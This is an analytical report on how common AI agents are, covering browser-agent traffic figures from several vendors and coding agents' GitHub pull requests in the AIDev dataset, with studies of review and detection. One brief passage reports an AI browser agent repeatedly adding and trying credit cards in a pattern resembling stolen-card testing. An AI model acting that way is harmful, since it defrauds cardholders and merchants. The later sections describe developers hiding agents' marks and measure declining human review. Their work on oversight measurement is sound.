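DataDome and HUMAN Security sell protection against bots. Microsoft Clarity is a free tool that shows website owners what their visitors do. Telltale Bot is a detection service that had been running for about two months when it published its figure. The four sources use different units and definitions, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

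| Data | Sample | Unit | What counts as an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome, third quarter of 2026 | Over 400 large companies | Requests | Crawlers as well as browser agents | Nearly 25 billion |
| DataDome, September 2026 | The same network | Requests | Browser agents only | 58.2 million |
| HUMAN Security, December 2025 | Some of its customers | Traffic volume | Agents that navigate pages, fill in forms or buy things | 1.7% of AI-driven traffic |
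| Microsoft Clarity, 13 August to 9 September 2026 | 230,511 sites | Sessions | Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Over 5.2 million |
| Microsoft Clarity, 28 November 2026 | 979 shopping sites | Sessions | The same three companies' agents, plus Meta's and Microsoft's | 0.09% of agent and human sessions |
| Telltale Bot, 30 days to 28 November 2026 | A few dozen customers | Visitors | AI assistants in a browser that runs JavaScript | 0.2% of visitors |

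DataDome's definition of an AI agent is by far the broadest, and it includes bots that don't carry out a task for a waiting user. Two of these, the Meta crawlers Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer, made 12.4 billion of the requests in the third quarter, or 49.7%, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's training crawlers, ClaudeBot and GPTBot, were also among the bots that made the most requests.

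DataDome also counts browser agents separately. The quarter's total of nearly 25 billion requests averages about 8.3 billion a month. Browser agents made 12.5 million requests in August, about 0.15% of that average, and 58.2 million in September, about 0.7%. September's actual share was probably a little lower, since the total was growing.

The same crawlers drove most of the growth reported earlier. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) reported in its title that "agentic traffic" had risen 45%, to 17.7 billion requests. If browser agents were no more common then than in September, they made less than 1% of those requests, so almost all of the increase came from other bots.

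### How agents can grow by 7,851% and remain rare

HUMAN Security reports that agent traffic grew 7,851% from 2024 to 2025. By December 2025, agents accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which HUMAN defines as traffic generated by AI systems or on their behalf. AI-driven traffic is part of automated traffic, so agents made up less than 1.7% of all automated traffic.

HUMAN Security itself seems to have confused agents' share of AI-driven traffic with their share of all traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes the company's Solomon as saying that "about 2%" of the online traffic it observed came from agents. If he meant the report's December figure, that can't be right, because the figure was 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of all traffic.

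The table uses the report's data to show how much each kind of AI traffic contributed to growth during 2025, with total AI-driven traffic in January set at 100. HUMAN's "scrapers" include bots such as ChatGPT-User, which fetch current information to answer a question.

| Kind of AI traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 | Increase | Part of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 | 66% |
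| Scrapers | 10 | 69 | 59 | 32% |
| Agents | Close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 3% |

Scrapers added about 12 times as much traffic as agents, although their growth rate, 597% from January to December, was far lower. Agents' growth rate, 7,851%, is so high because they made very few requests in 2024. In 2025, they made about 6,000 of every million AI-driven requests. That was 79.5 times their 2024 level, so the comparable figure for 2024 was about 75.

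Almost all those 6,000 requests came from two products. Comet accounted for 0.4% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and ChatGPT Agent for 0.2%, which together equal the whole agent share for the year after rounding. Atlas and OpenClaw, which HUMAN also gives as examples of agents, don't appear among the leading names. They may have been little used, or HUMAN may have failed to recognise them. HUMAN identifies operators partly by declared names, so it could also have counted some people's ordinary browsing in Comet as agent traffic.

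Much of the growth in DataDome's browser-agent figures also came from one product. Browser-agent requests rose 4.7-fold between August and September, but only 3.1-fold without Muse, which became fully available on 22 September. Muse made about 19.5 million requests that month and 29.1 million between 22 September and 3 October, so it must have made at least 9.6 million in the first three days of October, or 3.2 million a day. At that rate, it would make almost 100 million requests in a full month, so October's total was likely to rise steeply even without new users.

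A product's count can also fall quickly. Comet's requests on DataDome's network fell by 65% from July to September. People may have used it less, or DataDome may have become worse at recognising it.

### Agents compared with people

The October study from Microsoft Clarity contained over 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites. Packer (2026), who runs Telltale Bot, calculates in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* that this averages about 23 sessions per site in four weeks, or less than one a day. Agents would account for about 0.05% of sessions if the average site had 50,000 a month, and a little over 0.2% if it had 10,000.

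Microsoft emphasised the growth in agent use. It reported that weekly agent sessions rose 88% over three weeks, from an implied level of just over 1 million to almost 2 million. The average site in the study went from about five agent sessions a week to about nine.

The rise was probably uneven too. If the comparison ran from the first week of the study to the last, steady growth would have produced nearly 6 million sessions over the four weeks, well above 5.2 million. In that case, much of the increase must have come near the end. A product launch or a change in detection could cause such a late jump, so projecting the 88% forward would be unwise.

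Telltale Bot measured agents' share of visitors directly. Of 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, about 20,000 (0.2%) were agents and 44% were other bots. Excluding the other bots, agents were about 0.35% of visitors, or one in 300. Packer's definition fits browser agents well because it requires an AI assistant that uses a real browser and can act on a site for someone. But the sample included only a few dozen customers, so one or two large sites could change the result.

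A few days later, Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) gave a second comparison with people. It recorded 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human sessions on Saturday 28 November, the busiest day for both agents and people. There was about one agent session for every 1,100 human ones, even though Microsoft had selected the shopping sites with the most agent traffic.

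Telltale Bot's 0.35% of visitors is nearly four times Clarity's 0.09% of sessions, but the difference in units could account for the whole gap. Suppose 1,000 people each visit a shop four times in a month, and agents make four visits in total, each from a fresh browser that looks like a new visitor. Agents are then 0.4% of visitors but 0.1% of sessions. Telltale Bot also checks for agents that weren't in Clarity's figures, such as Grok Bot and Instinct.

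Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers over 5,000 websites, suggests a similarly small share before Muse's full release. In August 2026, bots made 35% of visits. The smallest of the 15 leading types of bot made 0.2% of bot visits, and agents that use a real browser weren't among the 15. If the list included every type down to that level, these agents made less than 0.2% of bot visits, or less than 0.07% of all visits. Assistants that only fetch pages to answer questions made 3.8% of bot visits, which would be at least 19 times as many as the browser agents made.

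Akamai, a network company similar to Cloudflare, counted nearly 4 million AI-agent requests to its US shopping customers on Black Friday 2025. Clarity recorded 480,165 agent sessions on Black Friday 2026. We can't use these counts to measure how much agent shopping grew, because one counts requests and the other sessions, and the companies have different customers. At eight requests per session, Akamai's count would be about 500,000 sessions, slightly more than Clarity's, but at two requests per session it would be about 2 million.

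### Sellers, samples and missed agents

All these companies stand to gain from interest in agents. On its sales page for *AI Agent Detection*, Fingerprint promises to reveal agents "that hide, like Meta Muse and Grok Bot". In *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026), Microsoft used its growth figure to introduce a dashboard for tracking agents. The announcement names Muse as an example of the agents behind the nearly 2 million weekly sessions, but the study covered only agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

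Packer's small number is more credible because he sells agent detection and had a reason to highlight a larger one. He admits that it is an odd headline for such a service. But his service, Telltale Bot, also detects ordinary bots, and the same article describes their 44% share of visitors as a growing concern for websites of all sizes, so the small figure for agents isn't entirely against his interests.

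The samples may be a bigger problem than the companies' motives. As Packer points out, Telltale Bot's customers, like Cloudflare's, tend to be website owners who suspect they have trouble with bots. The same is surely true of DataDome's and HUMAN's customers. Extra bots increase the total number of visitors and so lower agents' share, which is why Telltale Bot's figure rises from 0.2% to 0.35% when Packer leaves those bots out.

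But sites that pay for protection may also attract more agents than most. HUMAN found that 94% of agent traffic went to retail, media and travel sites. A sample with many shops and airlines would overestimate agents' share of all web visits. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

Shares can differ greatly between samples. ChatGPT-User alone generated 31.8% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN recorded in 2025. On Cloudflare's network, all user-action bots made only about 4% of AI-crawler requests in the third quarter, even excluding mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot. What a site offers, such as concert tickets or court records, probably affects these shares more than any difference in detection.

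The best reason to think these small shares are underestimates is that detectors miss some agents. If Telltale Bot caught only one agent visitor in seven, matching Cloudflare's detection rate in *FP-Agent*'s test, the true share would be 1.4% of all visitors, or 2.5% of those that aren't ordinary bots. That is many more agents than Packer reports, but still a small minority. This estimate is rough because Telltale Bot uses different tests from Cloudflare and some agents have far more users than others.

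### What the agents did on the sites

Actions are better evidence of agent use than visits because they show whether an agent went beyond reading. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the October study, Clarity recorded a checkout event in 25.21% of agent sessions and 14.65% of human sessions on the same sites. About 20% of agent sessions included a form submission, according to Packer.

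It makes sense that agents would reach the checkout more often, because people visit shops to look around, while someone who starts an agent usually has a task in mind. But Rijo found that the percentages seem to be based on only about 1.2 million of the 5.2 million sessions. If Clarity left out sessions with no recorded actions, about 300,000 of the 5.2 million sessions, or 6%, included checkout events.

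The events are also uncertain because Clarity infers some of them from button text and the way visitors use a page, and its guide warns of false positives. Clarity cannot separate an agent's actions from those of a person who takes over during the session. If an agent found a pair of shoes and then stopped for its user to log in and pay, Clarity would record a checkout in an agent session, although the user completed it.

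DataDome has similar evidence for Muse. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests reached sensitive pages. About 7.2% of all requests went to forms, 0.9% to login pages and 0.8% to pages for payments, shopping carts and new accounts. The traffic also followed a daily pattern that fits people's habits better than a scheduled crawl. Muse was therefore probably carrying out errands for users, but a request for a form doesn't show that the agent submitted it.

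HUMAN's breakdown for 2025 is similar. Product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, account pages 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. The 2.3% is compatible with Clarity's 25%, because HUMAN measured a share of traffic and Clarity a share of sessions. If every session covered 11 pages and a quarter of the sessions included one checkout page, checkout pages would make up 2.3% of all pages.

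HUMAN describes its checkout figure as evidence that agents complete purchases without direct human involvement, but traffic to a checkout page can't establish that, because the user may have taken over or the agent may have given up. Some of the activity isn't shopping. HUMAN observed an AI browser agent trying to add credit cards 11 times and to pay 6 times over two sessions, a pattern that resembles the testing of stolen cards.

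Completed purchases were rare even during the busiest shopping days of the year. Between 18 and 30 November, Clarity recorded about 5.1 million agent sessions on the 979 shopping sites. Roughly half included at least one action, such as adding a product to the cart or starting a checkout. Only 10,251, or about one in 500, included a purchase.

| Company | Agent sessions | Sessions with a purchase | Purchase rate |
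|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse) | 3,041,945 | 6,148 | 0.20% |
| OpenAI | 1,915,904 | 3,306 | 0.17% |
| Google | 73,817 | 63 | 0.09% |
| Anthropic | 53,643 | 379 | 0.71% |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 39,522 | 355 | 0.90% |

The purchase rate is an imperfect measure of how useful the agents were. It includes purchases that a person finished in the same session, but it misses cases where an agent compared ten coffee machines and its user later bought one on a phone. The low rate fits Microsoft Clarity's conclusion that people mostly use agents for browsing and research.

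Muse accounted for 59% of the agent sessions, so a count that relied on cryptographic signatures would have missed most of the agent sessions that Clarity found. A cash offer also raised Muse's numbers. Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase. Muse's daily sessions from Black Friday to Cyber Monday were 53% higher than in the previous nine days, and its sessions with purchases nearly doubled. The holiday probably explains some of this increase, but human sessions on the same sites rose by only 16% in Thanksgiving week.

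## The AIDev dataset: counting pull requests that agents sign

Microsoft Clarity could detect agents' visits to shops but often not the outcomes. Pull requests provide firmer evidence about agents that write code, because they show the proposed change, when it was submitted and whether the project accepted it. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) gathered these agents' pull requests from public GitHub repositories into AIDev, a dataset that many later studies use.

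### One search rule per agent

AIDev covers five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Li and colleagues wrote one GitHub search for each, based on a mark the agent normally leaves, and ignored anything older than a start date.

| Agent | What the search looks for | Start date | Found by 22 June 2025 |
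|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name beginning "codex/" | 16 May 2025 | 411,621 |
| Devin | The account "devin-ai-integration[bot]" | 24 December 2024 | 24,893 |
| Copilot | Branch name beginning "copilot/" | 1 January 2025 | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 1,509 |

For Copilot, Li and colleagues also checked the account name, which the search couldn't do. The start dates for Codex, Devin and Claude Code follow their release announcements. They found no official date for the other two agents, so they used 1 January.

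Some of these marks are much more reliable than others. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. For those three, AIDev depends on a branch name or a line of text, which the developer can change. A person can also name a branch "codex/login-fix" without using Codex, and the search would count the pull request as Codex's.

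### Twice as many pull requests in 40 days

The first version of the dataset contained 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reported 932,791 up to 1 August, from 72,189 developers in 116,211 repositories. The cumulative total doubled in 40 days, but agents weren't opening pull requests twice as fast.

The five agents had opened 456,535 pull requests by 22 June, and 411,621 of them came from Codex, which was released on 16 May. Between those dates, the agents therefore opened about 10,800 to 12,000 a day, depending on how many of the other pull requests came before Codex's release. Over the next 40 days they opened 476,256 more, or about 11,900 a day. At the earlier pace they would have opened at least 433,000 in those 40 days, so at least nine-tenths of the increase came from counting for longer and at most a tenth from a faster pace. A running total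 like this one would keep rising even if people used agents less every day.

This calculation assumes that the search rules stayed the same, which seems likely. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started from the August version in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* and checked it using the same branch names, account and phrase. Small revisions do occur, as in Russo's copy of the full dataset, which has 930,292 pull requests, about 2,500 fewer.

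One rule changed between versions, the minimum number of stars a repository needs to be in the AIDev subset that researchers use most. The first version required 500 stars, and its subset had 7,122 pull requests. The second requires 100, and its subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories. If the subset had only doubled, as the whole dataset did, it would have about 14,600 pull requests, so the lower threshold probably accounts for most of the growth.

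### Why Codex has 65% and Claude Code 1.4%

In the larger subset, Codex has 21,799 pull requests, Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459. Each agent's share depends heavily on which repositories are included.

| Agent | All repositories, June 2025 | At least 500 stars, June 2025 | Over 100 stars, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90.2% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Copilot | 3.6% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
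| Devin | 5.5% | 38.3% | 14.4% |
| Cursor | 0.4% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Code | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Codex dominated GitHub as a whole, but Devin was slightly ahead of it in the most popular projects. Much of Codex's early volume must therefore have come from little-known repositories, where one developer can both open and accept a pull request.

A few projects also account for much of the data. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, narrowed the larger subset to 19,403 merged pull requests in five programming languages. One repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of them, and the top two supplied 57.5%, or about 11,200. Codex must have written at least 5,000 of those 11,200, because the other four agents had only about 6,000 merged pull requests in the whole subset. If Codex wrote all 11,200, leaving out the two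 projects would cut its share of the larger subset from 65% to 47%.

Claude Code's tiny share has more to do with how people use it. Li and colleagues point out that developers mainly run Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, so GitHub data shows little of what these tools do. A developer might ask Claude Code for a fix, adjust a few lines and then open the pull request by hand. AIDev counts that pull request only if its description contains the co-author phrase, which often appears in a commit message instead.

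*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) also searched the commits. In 391 Java repositories, it found 7,067 merged pull requests involving Codex, 5,764 involving Copilot and 5,387 involving Claude Code. That is 1.3 Codex pull requests for each Claude Code one, compared with 47 in AIDev's larger subset.

Some of that difference reflects real growth in Claude Code's use, because Milanese and colleagues counted until April 2026. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied AIDev's rules to Python projects until November 2025 and still found 28 Codex pull requests for each one from Claude Code. The extra marks therefore probably explain much of the difference, though the programming language and the choice of repositories also differ. AIDev's ranking is not a reliable measure of how much developers use each agent.

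### How often projects accept agents' work

AIDev's great strength is that anyone can inspect the pull requests it counts. Each one has a date, a list of changed lines, any review comments and usually a decision. Researchers can therefore check whether a project merged the change and whether someone later had to repair it, whereas they can't tell from a token count whether a 31-round repair worked.

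The table compares merge rates in three samples. The first two columns use Li and colleagues' 2025 figures for projects with at least 500 stars, including a sample of people's pull requests from largely the same projects. The third column applies the rates for each kind of task from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) to the larger subset. The last column comes from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues.

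| Opened by | 500 stars, share of all | 500 stars, share of those decided | 100 stars, share of all | Python projects, share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 83% | | |
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 59% | 76% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 65% | 54% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 54% | 38% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 43% | 69% |

In the first sample, people had a higher acceptance rate than every agent. Copilot's 38% understates its performance because about 30% of its pull requests were still open when Li and colleagues stopped counting. Among pull requests with a decision, Copilot's acceptance rate was slightly higher than Devin's.

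An agent's acceptance rate can also vary widely between samples. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 157 projects, where maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Claude Code's rate therefore ranges from 53% to 84% across samples, a wider gap than most of those between agents in any one column.

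One reason is that agents do different kinds of work. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify pull requests by type from their titles and descriptions. New features and bug fixes together made up about 56% of Codex's pull requests and about the same share of people's. Bug fixes were 42% of Copilot's, which makes sense for an agent that often starts from a reported fault. Documentation was 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of people's.

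Projects accept documentation changes more often than new features. In the larger subset, they merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 81% of its new features. For Copilot, the figures were 61% and 38%. An agent can therefore raise its overall merge rate by writing more documentation, without getting better at programming.

Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, after adjusting for the agent and the change. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' work than in how they handled people's. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long as a typical one to resolve an agent's pull request, and about 2.2 times as long to resolve a person's.

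Comparisons that pool many projects can therefore mislead. Across all the repositories Milanese and colleagues studied, pull requests with and without agents changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). But within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part.

### What a pull request shows about supervision

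With Copilot, a maintainer typically assigns a GitHub issue to the agent, which writes the change and opens the pull request. An outsider can read the issue, see who assigned it and compare it with the resulting change. Li and colleagues show a case in which a reviewer commented on Copilot's code, and Copilot made another commit and replied.

Devin can explore a codebase by itself and select tasks through Slack or a web page, according to Siddiq and colleagues. If it finds the same crash this way, the public record may begin with the pull request. Someone may have approved the fix in a private Slack conversation, or nobody may have asked for it, and an outsider can't tell which. Both agents' pull requests come from bot accounts and look much alike.

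Most of AIDev has this problem. The larger subset contains 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most 15% of its pull requests have a linked issue that might explain why the work began.

In the first version's popular projects, agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to have a recorded review, though bots did some of the reviewing. 58% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 75% of people's. In the larger subset, where Codex has a much bigger share, Russo found a formal review on only 24% of pull requests. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 91% of pull requests, and on 98% of Codex's.

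A pull request with no recorded review may still have been read, since someone who runs Codex on their own project might check the change carefully before opening the pull request and merging it at once. In Russo's data, 57.7% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Merged pull requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

In the same repositories, agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's were, so the habits of projects that use agents don't fully explain the speed. This suggests lighter supervision on GitHub, but it can't show how much checking took place before the pull request was opened.

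A recorded review can also mislead, because the reviewer may be a bot rather than a person. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bots' comments can make review look more thorough than it was, unless researchers separate them from people's. In the first version of AIDev, GitHub's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on pull requests by Copilot, which is also a GitHub product.

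### When machines review more than people do

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the announcement. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests with such a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half received only an approval without one.

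The firm's merge rate and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed almost the same. An outsider who saw only those two figures would have missed the shift from human to automated review.

These figures come from a single company, which gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. Results from public projects are more mixed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted Copilot's automated reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

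*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect a few prolific people.

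But by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests with a trace of AI and to 46% for the rest. Recording only whether a pull request was reviewed would miss most of this decline. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, the share of pull requests with any human review fell below 30%.

### How many pull requests make a task

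Li and colleagues describe a developer who opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after opening 176 without one over three years. That is about a 340-fold increase in the daily rate, though the amount of useful work surely didn't rise that much. The pull requests made with the agent also changed the structure of the code less often than those made without it.

Three invented tasks show how loosely pull requests track delegation:

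- A developer asks an agent to replace an outdated date library in 12 repositories. The agent opens 12 pull requests, and the developer merges them all.
- Another asks why an app is slow. The agent investigates for an hour and writes an explanation, but opens no pull request.
- A third has an agent attempt the same fix four times, each in its own pull request, and merges the best one. The merge rate is 25%, although the task succeeded.

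AIDev would record three tasks as 16 pull requests, 13 of them merged. Bodkin and colleagues note that most contributions to the projects they studied span several pull requests.

Developers could also split their work into more pull requests to look more productive. He and colleagues tested for this because their company had made merged pull requests its official target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, while the number of files and commits in each stayed about the same, so splitting doesn't explain the company's increase in merged pull requests. AIDev's users would have to run the same test before treating a rise in pull requests as a rise in work.

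### A count without a total

AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests by agents but doesn't give the total number opened on GitHub, so it can't show what share of the work there agents do. If agents' pull requests doubled while the total tripled, agents' share would fall by a third even though their count had grown. Three of the studies above give a total for selected repositories.

| Study | Repositories | Counted until | Pull requests in the total | Share with a trace of AI |
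|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 489 in Python | 20 November 2025 | 220,612 closed | 4.3% |
| Milanese and colleagues | 391 in Java | 30 April 2026 | 114,134 merged | 16.1% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | 2,135 from organisations involved in AI | June 2026 | 54,000 to 162,000 merged per quarter | 17% by the end |

These figures don't form a trend. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used AIDev's narrower rules, while Milanese and colleagues also searched commits. The first two shares cover many months, including early 2025, when few people used agents, whereas the 17% comes from the end of the period Bodkin and colleagues studied.

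The choice of repositories pushes the first two shares up. Every Python project had at least one agent pull request, and every Java project had at least ten. A random sample of active projects would include some with none. Unmarked agent work pushes all three shares down, because each study counts it as a person's.

AI use in private repositories could look completely different. The company that He and colleagues studied attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by April 2026, using an internal label. None of them could appear in AIDev because the company's repositories are private.

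## Estimating agent-written code that carries no mark

Private repositories hold around 82% of the source code on GitHub, according to Heise's *GitHub*, a news report on the company's 2025 figures. Outsiders can't count agents' work there. They can read every change in public repositories, but an agent's work often carries no identifying mark.

### How the mark goes missing

OpenClaw leaves no mark in public code because it works through its user's GitHub identity. If someone asks it to fix a library and publishes the change, the project's history records a commit by that person. In its index of coding agents, Amplifying warns that OpenClaw's lack of detectable output is "not a sign of low usage".

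Other agents sign their work by default, but users can change or remove the signature. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, report that Claude Code's users can replace its signature with any text, and that Cursor's users and administrators can switch off its co-author line. Visual Studio Code's default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so the number of marked commits could have changed even if Copilot use did not.

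Some developers deliberately keep agents' marks off their work. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found instruction files in which developers told Claude Code not to sign commits, and an automatic job that deleted the labels Codex adds to pull requests. Other developers check an agent's work and then commit it by hand, which Robbes and colleagues suspect is common. Marks can also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* names this as a cause of undercounting.

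Developers have a reason to hide an agent's help if a project disapproves of it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits had no agent's mark, and the contributor said that AI tools had supplied only autocomplete. An outsider can't tell who was right, but a count based on marks would include the whole change as human-written.

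### Searching for more kinds of trace

AIDev relies on one search rule per agent. Robbes and colleagues used 196 rules for 63 agents, covering four kinds of trace:

- files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code
- agents named as the author or co-author of a commit
- branch names such as those beginning with "copilot/"
- labels on pull requests, such as "codex"

They also read each project's list of files to keep out of the repository, because a developer who uses that list to hide an agent's files has to name them there.

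Searching for several kinds of trace can find far more agent commits than searching for only one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that a combined search found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to autumn 2025. Searching only for commits from Anthropic's own account found 3.3% of them.

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents on 21 February 2026 and found them in 28,418, or 22.2%. Each project searched had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active shortly before the team drew up the sample. Of the projects with traces, 15,467 had agent files and 12,951 had traces only in commits or pull requests.

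The team then estimated how many agent-using projects it had missed. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the commit search found the same share of agent-using projects without files, the 12,951 projects it found were 61% of the real total, which would be about 21,220. That would raise the adoption rate to 28.7%.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag the fish from one catch, release them and make a second catch. If 61% of the tagged fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about 61% of all the fish. The method works only if being in one catch doesn't affect a fish's chance of being in the other.

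That condition is doubtful for code. A developer who keeps an agent's files out of the repository may well switch off its signature too. The commit search would then find fewer than 61% of the hidden projects, and 28.7% would be too low. But some projects with agent files may have set up an agent and never used it. Those projects make the commit search seem to miss more agent use than it does, which pushes the estimate up. Robbes and colleagues reasonably call the result very rough.

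| Search | Projects | Share with traces | Corrected for missed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| April 2026, largely the same projects | 127,670 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| April 2026, projects created after August 2025 | 12,794 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The April figures come from Robbes and colleagues' *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put adoption at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. Part of the rise comes from the method, because a project that merged one marked commit in 2025 still counts as an adopter in 2026, even if its developers never used an agent again.

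The adoption rate also differs greatly from agents' share of the work. In the February search, the median project with visible agent commits had agents' marks on only 6.7% of its commits since adoption.

The 72% figure for new projects needs more caution because a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months to qualify, which is easier with an agent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may favour projects that use agents.

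Robbes and colleagues also found indirect evidence of unmarked agent work. In the new projects, the median commit without an agent's mark added 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. They find it implausible that people are writing that much more by hand, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. But new projects have more code to write from scratch, so their commits might be larger anyway.

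Horikawa and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison because they follow the same repositories over time. The median unmarked commit changed 16 lines in 2020–21, 16 in 2023–24 and 21 between June 2025 and August 2026, when coding agents were widely available. The increase is consistent with more unmarked agent work, but it could also come from developers pasting more code from chatbots.

### 22,932 Java repositories

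In October 2026, Milanese and colleagues applied Robbes and colleagues' signals to Java repositories. They ran 25 searches for the branch names, labels and accounts of five agents, and found 22,932 repositories with at least one candidate agent contribution. They then chose 391 repositories to study in detail.

This number shows that agents' traces are widespread in Java, but it isn't an adoption rate, because the team searched only for repositories with traces and didn't count the rest. It is probably also too low, because the commit searches looked for agents only as authors. They would have missed a repository where Claude Code's only trace was its usual co-author line.

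Agents' share depends strongly on which repositories are counted. The team collected 336,041 merged pull requests that changed Java files, and 34% of them had a trace of one of the five agents. The share fell to 16% after the team made some smaller exclusions and kept only repositories with at least ten pull requests with a trace and ten without. Projects in which agents do nearly everything would have been dropped because they had too few pull requests by people.

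### Recognising an agent from its code

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can recognise agents' commits without the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, including about 170,000 with marks from Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google's agent Jules. They deleted the marks, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. Agents had made 5.9% of the test commits, according to the original marks.

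The table converts the results to 1,000 commits, of which agents made 59.

| What the detector read | Commits flagged | Really agents' | Really people's | Agents' commits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message and code | 88 | 29 | 59 | 30 |
| Code alone | 157 | 23 | 134 | 36 |

The detector that read only the code was wrong about 85% of the commits it flagged and missed 61% of the agents' commits. Reading the commit message helped mainly because agents write long ones: Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) likewise found that message habits distinguish one agent from another better than code changes do.

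When commits are of similar size, the code itself contains very little evidence of whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues paired Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month. The code-only detector gave the agent's commit the higher score in about 53% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

Some detectors have done much better on isolated pieces of code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* cites one that distinguished ChatGPT's code from people's with 93% accuracy. But if agents made 5.9% of commits, and a detector correctly classified 93% of agents' commits and 93% of people's, more than half of the commits it attributed to agents would be people's.

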